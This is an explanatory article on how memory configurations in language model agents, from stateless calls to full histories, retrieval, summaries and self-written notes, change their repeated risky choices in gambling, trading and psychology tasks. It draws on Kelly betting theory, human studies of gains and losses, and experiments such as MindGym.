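# How Persistent Memory and Context Change the Repeated Decisions of Language Model Agents

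## How a language model agent is given a memory

A language model agent is a large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, connected to software that lets it act, for example by placing an order, making a bet or running a command. Many of these agents face the same kind of decision repeatedly. A trading agent may review its account every few hours for weeks, calling the model at least once each time. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent can use its past only when the software supplies it as text. Persistent memory is information that the software stores outside the model and supplies in later decisions or sessions. The open question is how this information changes the agent's next choice, and in particular whether seeing its earlier wins and losses leads it to take more or less risk.

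Agents of this kind already handle money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which a model traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. It also describes a later fleet of more than 500 agents, mostly trading simulated money at live prices, whose logs contain 77,269 memory operations. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models for about 30 days on simulated accounts in cryptocurrency and US stocks, running each model with and without persistent memory.

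### A call that starts from nothing

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, and using the model does not change them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, therefore write a call as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The function keeps no state between calls, so if a second request depends on the first, the second prompt has to contain the first request and its answer.

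Chat products appear to remember a conversation because they resend it to the model with every message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation that its interface is stateless by default and that they must send the full history with each request. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers until five minutes after the last request. According to the same documentation, developers can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. The model cannot check this history against anything, so a researcher can give it an invented losing streak and see what it bets next.

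The harness is the code that assembles prompts, reads the model's answers and carries out the actions. Van Duijn and colleagues write "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". Any continuity the agent has comes from the harness.

### The loop

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-Psych-Agent*, set the process out in symbols for MindGym, their collection of 25 psychology tasks that an agent can play. Slightly shortened, one decision at step t runs like this:

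```
context        cₜ = C(I, oₜ, mₜ, Aₜ)
reply          uₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
action         aₜ = parse(uₜ)
environment    sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ),   oₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ₊₁)
memory         Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, eₜ),   where eₜ = (oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)
```

The harness builds the context cₜ, all the text the model receives for one call, from the instructions I, the current observation oₜ, selected memory mₜ and the list Aₜ of permitted actions. The model π produces a reply, and the harness extracts an action from it. The environment moves to a new state s, and the agent receives part of that state as its next observation. The harness then adds the completed step (the observation, the action and the result) to the store M.

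The store, M, is easy to confuse with m, the past information shown in the context. The store may hold every round ever played while the context shows six. Most differences between agents' memories come from how M and m differ. An agent's memory configuration is the rule that determines which past information it sees when it chooses.

A run like this is a closed loop because the agent's choices determine what it faces next and what its memory will later contain. In a replay, the agent instead receives a fixed history, perhaps a human player's, and its answers don't affect what comes next. Replay can give different models identical histories, but it can't show whether a bad streak makes further bad results more likely. For closed loops, the natural comparison is a matched pair of runs with the same model and environment but different memory configurations. But Cao and colleagues point out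 that matching fixes only the starting conditions. Once the two agents choose differently, they differ in their histories as well as in how they read them.

### One prompt at round 20

Suppose an agent starts with 100 dollars and plays many rounds on three slot machines, A, B and C, which come up in turn. In each round the agent bets any amount from zero to its whole balance on that round's machine. A win adds the bet to the balance and a loss subtracts it. The odds differ between machines, and nobody tells the agent what they are. After 13 rounds the balance is back at 100 dollars, and the next six rounds go as follows.

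| Round | Machine | Balance before | Stake | Result | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | B | 100 | 20 | win | 120 |
| 15 | C | 120 | 12 | loss | 108 |
| 16 | A | 108 | 27 | loss | 81 |
| 17 | B | 81 | 27 | loss | 54 |
| 18 | C | 54 | 27 | win | 81 |
| 19 | A | 81 | 9 | win | 90 |

In round 20, machine B comes up again. Every agent's prompt contains the instructions and the observation (round 20, machine B, balance 90 dollars). The rest of the prompt depends on how the agent's memory is configured.

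| Memory configuration | What the prompt adds at round 20 |
|---|---|
| Stateless | Nothing |
| Full history | Records of rounds 1 to 19 |
| Recent window of six | Records of rounds 14 to 19 |
| Retrieval of six by similarity | Records of rounds 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, all on machine B |
| Summaries | A paragraph on rounds 1 to 8; a paragraph on rounds 9 to 17 ("rose to 120, then three losses in a row"); records of rounds 18 and 19 |
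| Notes the agent writes itself | One note, last rewritten in round 19: "B has won 2 of 6. Stay under a quarter of the balance." |

The stateless agent sees only the instructions and the current observation. If the instructions mention the starting balance, it can work out that it is 10 dollars down, but it cannot tell whether it lost the money gradually or lost a larger amount and then recovered some of it.

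The other agents have different evidence about the same machine. The window shows one win and one loss for B. The retrieved rounds show two wins in six, assuming the note in the table is accurate, but they don't show the three losses in a row, because those happened on three different machines. The summaries include the streak but may leave out which machines it happened on. Agents with memory can therefore have different evidence even when they have the same history length (the number of past rounds shown), as the window and retrieval agents do with six rounds each.

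Cao and colleagues measure the similarity between rounds by word counts to decide which ones to retrieve. The harness takes the cosine between the counts for the current observation and for each past one, and breaks ties in favour of recent rounds. In the slot machine game, a past round on machine B matches the current one because both observations contain the letter B. A round on machine A that began with 90 dollars, like the current one, would score about as well, since a shared number counts as much as a shared machine.

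A harness commonly lets the history grow to a set size and then replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Cao and colleagues instead use surprise to decide when to summarise. The model forecasts what will happen, and the harness scores how surprising the outcome was. When the surprise exceeds the recent average by more than one standard deviation, the harness closes that stretch of play and has the model summarise it in at most 1,800 characters.

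An agent that writes its own notes takes compaction to its limit. In the design of Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Context Management*, every reply contains a rewritten note along with the action:

```
(mₙ, aₙ) ~ π(· | x, mₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)
```

The next prompt holds only the task, the note and the newest observation, so the agent permanently loses anything it leaves out of the note. In a test of four models on 89 computer-terminal tasks, the longest note was 1,403 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three of the models solved fewer tasks with notes than with the full history, by 5.6 to 18 percentage points. The fourth, Kimi K3, did about as well either way. Terminal work differs from gambling, but the losses suggest that a note is a poor substitute for the full history unless the model is good at judging what it will need later.

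Notes and retrieval also combine. The memory agents in Zhao and colleagues' trading experiment can store an entry made of a condition, an observation and a rule, and can search the store when they next decide. The harness ranks entries by meaning and by age:

```
score = 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × 0.5^(d/7)
```

where d is the entry's age in days. A week-old lesson with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.66. One written today with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.68 and comes out ahead. The weighting is a designer's guess about how fast markets change, and it tilts the agent towards whatever happened to it lately.

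These choices also change the length of the prompt. Across the three models that Cao and colleagues tested, the prompt for each decision was about 34,000 to 36,000 tokens long with full history, about 2,600 to 4,100 with the window of six, and between 400 and 2,100 for the stateless agent. Turning on memory therefore makes the prompt much longer, and that length can itself affect a model's choices, whatever the history contains.

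### Four things that go by the name of memory

Writers on agents use the word loosely, and the symbols help to keep its meanings apart.

Continuous context is a conversation that keeps growing within one session. Each new call contains everything since the start, including the model's earlier replies word for word. Records like those in the slot machine example keep only what the agent saw, did and got, and leave out its reasoning. Both can include the same 19 outcomes, but only the conversation includes the reasoning that led the agent to stake 27 dollars in round 16.

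Storage across sessions persists after a conversation ends, so M is not empty when a new session begins. Cao and colleagues wipe M before every run, so what they call memory lasts only for a single game. Zhao and colleagues also start with an empty store, but they keep it through a month of separate decision rounds four hours apart. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory of trading agents into working memory, vector storage and structured knowledge bases. The working memory is roughly the context, and the other two are ways of organising M.

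Account state is part of s. It consists of balances, open positions and other facts about the environment that persist whether or not the agent has a memory. If every record the slot machine player has were deleted, it would still own 90 dollars. Account state and memory can be hard to separate in practice. Zhao and colleagues' agents without persistent memory could look up their balances and positions, and a tool also returned their recent trading decisions with profits and losses, so they still had a record of their recent decisions and results.

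Knowledge in the weights belongs to π. It comes from training and is the same in every run, though it may include things that look like experience, such as the price history of a stock the agent is supposedly trading for the first time. A developer could add new experience to the weights through further training, which van Duijn and colleagues count as a form of memory. But they think this is too slow for most applications, which is why agents get their memory through the context.

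### Measuring risk

The most direct measure of risk-taking is the share of the balance staked, which is the stake divided by the balance just before the bet. In rounds 14 to 19, the shares are 20, 10, 25, 33, 50 and 11 percent. In trading, the counterpart is the size of a position relative to the account, which can exceed 100 percent with borrowed money. Raising the share after a loss is called loss chasing. By this definition, an agent that keeps betting the same amount while losing will look like a loss chaser, because its balance shrinks. In rounds 16, 17 and 18, for example, the agent bet 27 dollars each time, but its share rose from 25 to 50 percent. It therefore helps to check the dollar amounts too.

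The bankruptcy rate is the fraction of runs that end with nothing left to stake. Estimating it requires many runs of the same game. The rate depends on the rules as well as the agent, so a cap on stakes or an early final round will lower it even if the agent is just as willing to take risks.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak. The player's balance peaked at 120 and later fell to 54, so the maximum drawdown is (120 − 54) / 120, or 55 percent. The final balance alone would not show this fall, since the player started the six rounds with 100 and ended with 90.

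Tail loss is the average size of an account's worst losses over a period. Zhao and colleagues average the worst 5 percent of hourly returns, counting both cash and the market value of open positions. In a 30-day run, that means the worst 36 of 720 hours. Six rounds are too few to isolate the worst 5 percent, but the two worst, at −33 and −25 percent, average −29 percent.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which counts gains and losses in the same way. It is about 28 percent for the six rounds, and nearly half of the variance comes from the 50 percent win in round 18. A rise in volatility may therefore mean that an agent has started making larger gains.

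Only the share staked describes a decision. The other measures also depend on luck, which in short runs can affect them more than the decisions do. If round 16 had been a win, with the same dollar stakes and every other result unchanged, the maximum drawdown would have been 20 percent instead of 55 percent.

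## What theory predicts when past outcomes are remembered

If the slot machine player knew the odds and each round were independent, it could ignore its first 19 rounds and decide from its 90-dollar balance alone. Earlier wins and losses would have changed its balance but not the value of the next bet. Since it doesn't know the odds, those rounds are its only evidence about the machines, and it should use them.

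### Betting at known odds

The usual benchmark for known odds comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which considers a gambler who can reinvest winnings and play indefinitely. Staking everything on each favourable bet gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler will eventually go broke. Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b dollars per dollar staked, and the gambler always stakes the share f. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the growth rate per round settles at

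```
G(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)
```

which is largest at

```
f = p − (1 − p)/b
```

This formula does not depend on past results, because the logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term per round, and with independent odds the same f maximises every term.

Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm, gave people 25 dollars to bet on a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. Here b is 1, so the formula's bet is always 20 percent of the current balance. That is 5 dollars at first, then 6 after a win or 4 after a loss. Few players came close to this, and some even bet on tails. Only 21 percent reached the maximum payout of 250 dollars, although the firm calculated that 95 percent should have.

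Now take a bet with a 30 percent chance of returning three times the stake. The profit on a win is twice the stake, so b = 2 and

```
f = 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −0.05
```

A negative share would mean taking the casino's side of the bet, which the player can't do, so the best stake is zero. Each dollar staked returns 90 cents on average, so a gambler who cared only about expected money would refuse too. The best stake is zero in every round, at any balance and after any streak. A stateless agent can work this out as well as an agent with full history, and if the agent with memory bets more, it has not learned anything that justifies the bet.

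An agent's objective can change which bet is best. Kelly noted that in a game with a fixed end, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. An agent told to reach 200 dollars by round 30 may have a reason to take a bad bet if nothing else will get it there. Even then, it needs to know only its balance and how many rounds remain. Past losses may also give an agent reason to doubt the stated odds. If a bet has a 30 percent chance of winning, twenty straight losses should happen in about one of every 1,250 runs of twenty bets. An agent that sees such a streak could reasonably suspect that the true odds are worse, which would be another reason not to bet.

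### When the odds have to be learned

*Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) extends the benchmark to a gambler who doesn't know the odds. In its basic case, the best share to bet is a linear function of the gambler's current estimate, which combines prior beliefs with the results so far. For an even-money bet like those in the slot machine game, the share is 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the estimated chance of winning, or zero if p̂ is below one half.

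Suppose the player begins by treating every possible probability of winning as equally likely. After w wins in n rounds on a machine, its estimate is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Six wins in eight rounds give an estimate of 70 percent and a stake of 40 percent of the balance. The stake should then fall to 27 percent if the player loses the ninth round, or rise to 45 percent if it wins. The player is responding correctly to evidence, though someone who saw only the stakes might think it was nervous.

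But the evidence has to be about that bet. If the machines' odds are unrelated, the three straight losses in rounds 15 to 17 count as one loss against each machine. A player that cuts its stake on B as if B had lost three times is reacting to the streak. If the odds never change, the order of B's results doesn't matter either, so a recent loss should count no more than an old one. Markets do change, so a trading agent has some reason to weight recent results more heavily.

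### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that a learner that repeats what has worked, and gets results only from the options it chooses, becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. If an option starts with lucky results, the learner keeps choosing it and finds out that it overrated the option, but after an unlucky start it stops choosing the option and never collects the results that would correct its estimate. This bias is called the hot stove effect, after a story that Fujikawa retells in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards won't jump even on a cold one.

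Suppose a player repeatedly draws from a fair gamble that wins or loses one dollar, and continues only while its running total is not negative. The chance that the player is still playing is 50 percent after one draw, 37.5 percent after four and 24.6 percent after ten. After ten draws, about three quarters of such players have quit, each one dollar down. The rest are about 3.06 dollars ahead on average, so the players as a group have lost nothing. But if each player averages its own results per draw, the mean of those averages is about −0.49 dollars, even though the gamble's true value is zero.

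Quitting a fair gamble costs nothing on average. With the 60 percent coin, a one-dollar bet earns 20 cents on average, but under the same rule two thirds of players would eventually quit.

The bias can also appear when a player samples less after poor results but doesn't quit. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner that draws twice from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, then draws ten more times if its average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because the extra draws correct a high first average more than a low one, so a first average of +1 falls to 1/6 in expectation, while a first average of −1 rises only to −2/3.

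More careful reasoning doesn't remove the effect entirely. A Bayesian learner accounts for how few results it has seen, and Denrell proved that such learners' estimates are right on average across all the options they might face. But if they sample more after good results, most of them still end with an estimate below the average they started from, and a smaller number end well above it. So an agent with memory could become more cautious in most runs without making any mistake in its reasoning.

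The bias should be strongest when declining an option means learning nothing about it. It should be weaker for an agent that halves its stake but still observes the whole result, or for a trading agent that can follow the price of a coin it doesn't own. Replaying a recorded history can't produce the bias, but the history will already contain it if the recorded player quit early.

Memory configuration also matters. Denrell and March found that less reliable recall makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also slower to leave bad ones. A stateless agent is the extreme case, since it can't be put off by an unlucky start or learn to leave a bad machine. If an agent sees only the six most recent rounds, and the harness counts rounds it sat out, a bad result would disappear after six more rounds and the agent might then try the machine again. Retrieval by similarity could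 bring the same loss back every time the machine came up.

### People after gains and losses

People also change their bets after gains and losses even when there is nothing to learn from them. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, reported experiments with real money and named two patterns. In the house-money effect, people take more risk after a gain. In the break-even effect, people who have lost find a bet especially attractive if it offers a chance to recover their losses.

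The common explanation is mental accounting, in which people keep a running total for an episode of gambling and judge the next bet against it. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) models this by weighing losses more than gains, except for losses that only use up earlier winnings. Suppose losses weigh double and a person is offered a coin toss to win 6 dollars or lose 5. Taken alone, the bet is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and the person refuses. With 10 dollars of winnings from the same episode, it is worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, and the person accepts. If the bet is four times as large, the possible loss of 20 dollars exceeds the winnings by 10, and that excess weighs double. The bet is then worth 12 − 15 = −3, and the person refuses. The model therefore predicts bolder bets only up to the amount already won.

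Earlier studies disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after a loss. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that it depends on whether the loss is realized, meaning that money has actually left the account. People took less risk after a realized loss and more after the same loss on paper. Imas's explanation is that realizing a loss closes the running total, so the next bet starts from zero.

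Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 people. Each could bet up to 2 euros on each of four lotteries, in which one number on a die paid seven times the stake and the other five paid nothing. The experimenters settled the account after the third lottery for one group and left it open for the other. After losses, the open-account group bet 16 cents more on the last lottery than the settled group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The original study had found a difference of 38 cents. People bet less after settled losses, but they did not clearly bet more after unsettled, or paper, losses. After gains, the open-account group bet 22 cents more than the settled group, a significant difference, and almost nobody with paper gains bet more than they had won.

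The realization effect also depends on the type of bet. The die lottery is positively skewed, with a small chance of a large win. When Merkle and colleagues gave another 304 people symmetric or negatively skewed lotteries, they found no significant realization effect. This fits the break-even motive, because a likely but small win can't recover several losses at once. Mueller Dethard (2018) adds that the effect appears reliably only when money physically changes hands, a condition that is hard to meet with software agents.

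Other studies suggest reinforcement, in which people take more risk after gains and less after losses. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, found this pattern among people who mostly chose negatively skewed gambles, whether or not their results had been settled. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports similar behavior among horse-race bettors, who bet more boldly after gains and more cautiously after losses. They liked to break even but did not necessarily choose riskier bets to do so. Across the human studies, then, losses do not consistently increase or decrease risk-taking.

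*The formation of risk preferences through small-scale events* (Angerer, Dutcher and colleagues, 2021) studied 759 primary school children, some of whom won or lost a small lottery by chance. Ten months later, the winners put more tokens into a different lottery with known 50 percent odds. What the children remembered of the first result, rightly or wrongly, made no further difference, so the experience had changed the children themselves. A language model agent with fixed weights can't change in this way, and it can react to a past result only if some trace of that result is in its context.

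That trace can exist without persistent memory. A stateless trading agent that sees a position's purchase price beside its current price can see a paper loss and might try to win it back. Researchers have tested language models for the realization effect, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a model trained on human writing will handle money the way people do.

### Four rival predictions

An agent given memory might become more cautious or take more risk. It might also become better calibrated, meaning its stakes match the true odds more closely, or it might just repeat what it finds in its record.

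| Prediction | Reason | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| More caution | An unlucky start goes uncorrected | The agent avoids a good option after early losses, but returns once it sees the results of rounds it sat out |
| More risk | The agent gambles with winnings or tries to recover losses | At known odds and equal balances, it stakes more when the history shows a gain or loss than when it shows neither |
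| Better calibration | Past results are evidence about unknown odds | It stakes more on good options and less on bad ones, and ignores past results when it knows and trusts the odds |
| Mere repetition | The model continues the pattern in its context | Its stakes follow the earlier stakes even after a researcher swaps the wins and losses |

The bet with a 30 percent chance of a threefold return is a useful test of risk-taking because the right stake is always zero. Suppose three agents each have 90 dollars, but one started with 120, one with 60 and one with 90. Neither wealth nor learning can explain a difference between their bets. A winning 15-dollar bet would earn the first agent the 30 dollars it needs to break even, so stakes clustered around 15 dollars would suggest that it is trying to recover its loss. For the second agent, the house-money effect predicts stakes of up to 30 dollars,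 the amount it has won.

An agent that only repeats its past actions can appear to follow one of the other patterns. For example, an agent that raised its stakes during a losing streak may keep raising them just to continue the sequence in its record, which would look like loss chasing. A researcher can check for this by making the earlier stakes in the record equal while leaving the results and final balance unchanged. An agent that has sat out ten rounds may also sit out the eleventh, either because it still thinks the machine is bad or because its record shows ten zeros. If it then sees that betting would have won in eight of those ten rounds, an agent that learns from results should start betting again, while one that only copies its past actions would keep sitting out.

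## Experiments that turn memory on and off in solo decision tasks

Outside trading, at least two experiments compare the risky choices a model makes with and without its own history. One is the MindGym study by Cao and colleagues. The other is *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), in which two models chose between gambles and sure amounts. These experiments can show whether memory changes which risks an agent accepts, and whether it leads to better choices or just to repeated ones. They can't show loss chasing, because the agents never decide how much to bet.

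### Better choices in MindGym

Cao and colleagues ran three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash) on all 25 tasks. Each model played each task in five memory configurations (stateless, full history, window, retrieval and summaries), with the same five random seeds in each configuration, so the runs form matched pairs. Of the 1,875 planned runs, 1,812 finished. The researchers turned off extended reasoning and told the models to reply with only an action. An agent that reasons before it acts might use the same history differently.

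Seventeen of the tasks have a best choice at each decision. In these tasks, agents with memory made the best choice more often than the stateless agent, by an average of 7.5 percentage points across the four kinds of memory (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 12.3). The average gain was positive in 14 of the 17 tasks. Testing three models with four kinds of memory on 17 tasks gives 204 comparisons with the stateless agent. The agent with memory did better in 149, worse in 45 and equally well in 10.

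Part of this gain is unsurprising because some of the tasks are impossible without memory. In the N-back task, the agent sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. With matches and non-matches weighted equally, GPT's accuracy was 49.7 percent without memory, which is no better than guessing, and 77.5 percent with full history.

Experiential risk learning provides more evidence about risk. The agent chooses 110 times between labelled options with unknown payoffs, and it also sees 66 results that it did not choose. Agents with full history did better than agents with a six-record window in all 15 comparisons (three models with five seeds each), by 10.9 percentage points on average. This fits the prediction of better calibration, since six records hold little evidence about several options. The 66 extra results should also weaken the hot stove effect.

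A longer history did not help in every task. In Castle two-step, the agent opens two doors in a row to reach resources whose prices vary between rounds. It reached the best outcome 1.5 points less often with full history than with the window. In N-back, the window beat retrieval by 3.3 points, again in all 15 comparisons. This is probably because retrieval can leave out recent letters or disturb their order. Cao and colleagues warn that five seeds are too few to rank the configurations within a single task.

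### What memory did in the risk tasks

Three of MindGym's tasks come from standard psychological tests of risk-taking. In the balloon task, each pump adds points, but the player loses them if the balloon bursts, and doesn't know when it will. In the Columbia card task, the player turns over cards one by one and can stop at any time, knowing how much a winning card adds, how much a losing card subtracts and how many losing cards there are. In the Iowa gambling task, the player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay more per draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less per draw but make money overall.

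The table gives the range across the three models, next to the average for people whose data the researchers had set aside.

| Measure | People | Stateless | Full history | Window | Retrieval | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps per balloon | 36.7 | 2.4–3.6 | 1.5–4.3 | 1.9–5.3 | 2.1–3.7 | 1.5–4.3 |
| Columbia cards per round | 5.0 | 0.9–1.8 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.7–0.9 |
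| Iowa draws from good decks | 56% | 53–61% | 70–91% | 55–89% | 37–61% | 71–78% |

In the balloon task, memory made no clear difference. Every agent was far more cautious than people, and balloons burst only 3 to 4 percent of the time, compared with about a third for people. The stateless agents had no bad experiences to remember but stopped just as early, so their caution must come from the model itself or from the instructions, not from the hot stove effect. The behavior looks similar because an agent that always stops early never finds out how far it could have gone.

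The Columbia card task gives the clearest evidence that memory reduces risk-taking. The model that turned over the most cards with full history turned over about as many as the model that turned over the fewest without memory. All three models therefore turned over fewer cards with full history, apart from a possible tie. Summaries had a similar effect. The player knows the odds, so better calibration can't explain the change. The models may have become more cautious after losses, or they may have repeated their earlier decisions to stop.

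In the Iowa task, full history and summaries raised the share of good draws for all three models. The increase could reflect learning or caution, because the good decks also have smaller losses. Retrieval did no better than no memory. Every round offers the same four decks, so the current observation may give the harness little information for finding similar records.

MindGym also has two tasks in which the agent chooses between lotteries or between a safe and a risky option, mostly with stated odds. Cao and colleagues include both among the 17 tasks and count the option with the higher average payoff as best. They plot the results for each memory configuration but don't give the numbers, so the size of any effect of memory on gambling at known odds is unclear.

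### Why predictable choices look human

Cao and colleagues also tested whether memory makes agents choose more like people. For each task, they trained a small neural network on human choices, using data from more than 500 participants, to predict a person's next choice from what had happened so far. For tasks with distinct options, the networks beat chance by an average of 37.6 percentage points when tested on new people. The researchers then scored each agent by the average log probability the network assigned to its actions. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and people score 1, the average rose from 0.664 without memory to 0.885 with it. Every model scored highest with full history.

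A weakness of this score is that an agent can raise it by matching people's choice frequencies less closely. Suppose that in some situation people choose deck C 70 percent of the time and deck D 30 percent of the time. An agent that does the same gets an average score of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3, or −0.61. An agent that always chooses C gets log 0.7, or −0.36. The second agent scores higher even though it never chooses D.

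Two other quantities separate these cases. Let π(a) be the agent's probability of taking action a, and p(a) the human network's probability. Then

```
expected score   Σ π(a) log p(a) = − H − D
entropy          H = − Σ π(a) log π(a)
KL divergence    D = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / p(a)]
```

Action entropy, H, measures how unpredictable the agent is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, measures how far its probabilities are from the human ones. The agent that copies the human mixture has H = 0.61 and D = 0, while the agent that always chooses C has H = 0 and D = 0.36. The score rises when either H or D falls.

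To estimate entropy and divergence, the researchers sent the saved prompts to DeepSeek and Qwen again and recorded the probability of each possible action. They could not do this for GPT because its interface did not return probabilities. With full history, DeepSeek's score rose by 0.228, of which 0.174 came from lower entropy and 0.054 from lower divergence. Across full history, the window and summaries, lower entropy accounted for 76 to 95 percent of the gain in both models. With retrieval, divergence rose. No change in divergence relative to the stateless agent remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that memory makes agents more predictable than that it makes them more human.

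The human-likeness score can be badly misleading on the N-back task. Without memory, GPT answered "non-match" on 96.3 percent of trials, yet its human-likeness score was 1.10, above the level for people. With full history, it could do the task, but its score fell to 0.98.

### Repeating earlier choices

An agent may become more predictable because it has found the best option, or because it copies the past choices in its record. The Iowa task results fit the first explanation fairly well. With full history, the models switched decks on 3 to 20 percent of draws, compared with 14 to 33 percent without memory and 52 percent for people, and they mostly stayed with good decks.

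Castle two-step fits the second explanation better. Prices vary, so a door that gave a high reward in one round may be a poor choice in the next. Stateless agents chose the same first door as in the previous round 36 to 48 percent of the time, while agents with full history did so 67 to 96 percent of the time, with GPT at the top of that range. Simulated players based on the human network repeated the door about half the time. When a rewarded round was followed by one with the opposite goal, people repeated their first choice 25 percent of the time. GPT with full history, a window or summaries did so 81 to 99 percent of the time, as did DeepSeek with every kind of memory. These agents kept repeating a choice after the reason for it no longer applied. Even so, GPT with full history had a human-likeness of 1.25 on this task.

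Cao and colleagues also compared agents' whole runs in nine tasks with 10,000 simulated human runs for each setting, using 44 features such as how often a player switches. Without memory, 53 percent of the agents' features fell within the human range, compared with 34 percent with full history and between 43 and 47 percent with the other kinds of memory. But memory brought some features, such as how much the last reward affects the next choice, closer to human behavior. Each record contains both an action and its result, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing past choices from that of seeing their results.

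### Gambles with earlier answers in view

Marks and Vollberg's first study comes closer to isolating the effect of past choices. They offered GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 a series of choices between a fifty-fifty gamble and a sure amount, with sums from 20 pence to 12 pounds. In one condition, each choice had its own prompt. In the memory condition, the prompt also listed the earlier questions and the model's answers. That history contained no wins or losses, so it gave the model no information about the next gamble.

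Seeing their earlier answers did not make the models nearly as loss-averse as people. The researchers estimated how heavily the models weighed losses compared with gains. A weight of 1 means losses and gains count equally, and a classic estimate for people is 2.25. Across the conditions, the estimates were 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5-nano and 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi. If value is otherwise proportional to money, a model with a weight of 1.28 would accept an even chance of losing 10 pounds only if it could win at least 12.80 pounds, compared with 22.50 pounds at the human weight.

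The history had a larger effect on how the models rated money. Marks and Vollberg asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When a model rated each outcome in isolation, the ratings grew roughly with the amount raised to a power between 0.16 and 0.20, so the rating for 10 pounds was only about one and a half times as strong as the rating for 1 pound. When the model could see earlier ratings, the power was between 0.34 and 0.56, so the rating for 10 pounds was about 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong. But the ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the amounts of money did. An agent may therefore describe gains and losses differently without changing its bets.

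The second study used stock trades instead of abstract gambles. The history included only ratings, to keep the models from falling into a pattern by reading their own earlier choices. In most conditions the models chose the option with the higher average payoff almost every time. Only Kimi with memory varied noticeably. In MindGym, memory had made choices less variable, but those agents could see their past actions and Kimi could not. This is consistent with MindGym's agents varying less because they repeated their past actions, though the evidence comes from only one model in one task.

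*RevengeBench* (2026) also directly compares a continuous conversation with a reset, but it measures learning instead of risk. Agents run experiments on a hidden decision rule and try to reconstruct it. GPT-5 closed 71.9 percent of the gap between its starting guess and the rule with a continuous conversation, and 67.2 percent when the harness cleared the conversation after every round. Clearing the conversation lowered the results of three other models by between 1.1 and 3.3 points. The agents kept their own notes in both conditions, so the difference comes from information that the notes left out.

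### Exploring with raw and summarised histories

Bandit experiments test what kind of history an agent needs to learn. A bandit is like the slot machine game without stakes. The player picks one machine each round and tries to earn as much as possible, which means balancing trying out machines it knows little about against returning to the one that has paid best so far.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on this problem in 2024. According to Cao and colleagues, only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its history that the software prepared.

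Later experiments use both kinds of history. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), the model plays four machines for 300 rounds. Its prompt lists the choice and reward from every earlier round, so by the last round it has to find the pattern in 299 records. In *DORA Explorer* (2026), the model chooses among five coloured buttons and sees only how many times it has pressed each one and the average reward. If the odds never change, this summary contains all the relevant information and saves the model a lot of counting. If the odds drift, an average over the whole game can hide a recent change that the full list would show.

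Evidence from 2026 suggests that models still explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model repeatedly chooses which of two other agents should do a job. One agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, and the other's success rate is set between 10 and 90 percent in different versions of the experiment. The models often commit early to one agent and choose it almost every time afterwards, even when they prefer it because of a few lucky or unlucky results. The experiment compares them with upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus to each option's average result. The bonus is larger for options with fewer trials, so an early failure doesn't rule an option out.

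*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the agent follow an established exploration method instead of relying on its own judgment. The agent stores a belief about each machine in words, at first treating every possible chance of winning as equally likely. In each round, one model call draws a plausible chance of winning for each machine from these beliefs, and another picks the machine with the highest draw. If machine A has won its only round and machine B has lost its only round, the method still chooses B one time in six. The model had little difficulty picking the highest draw.

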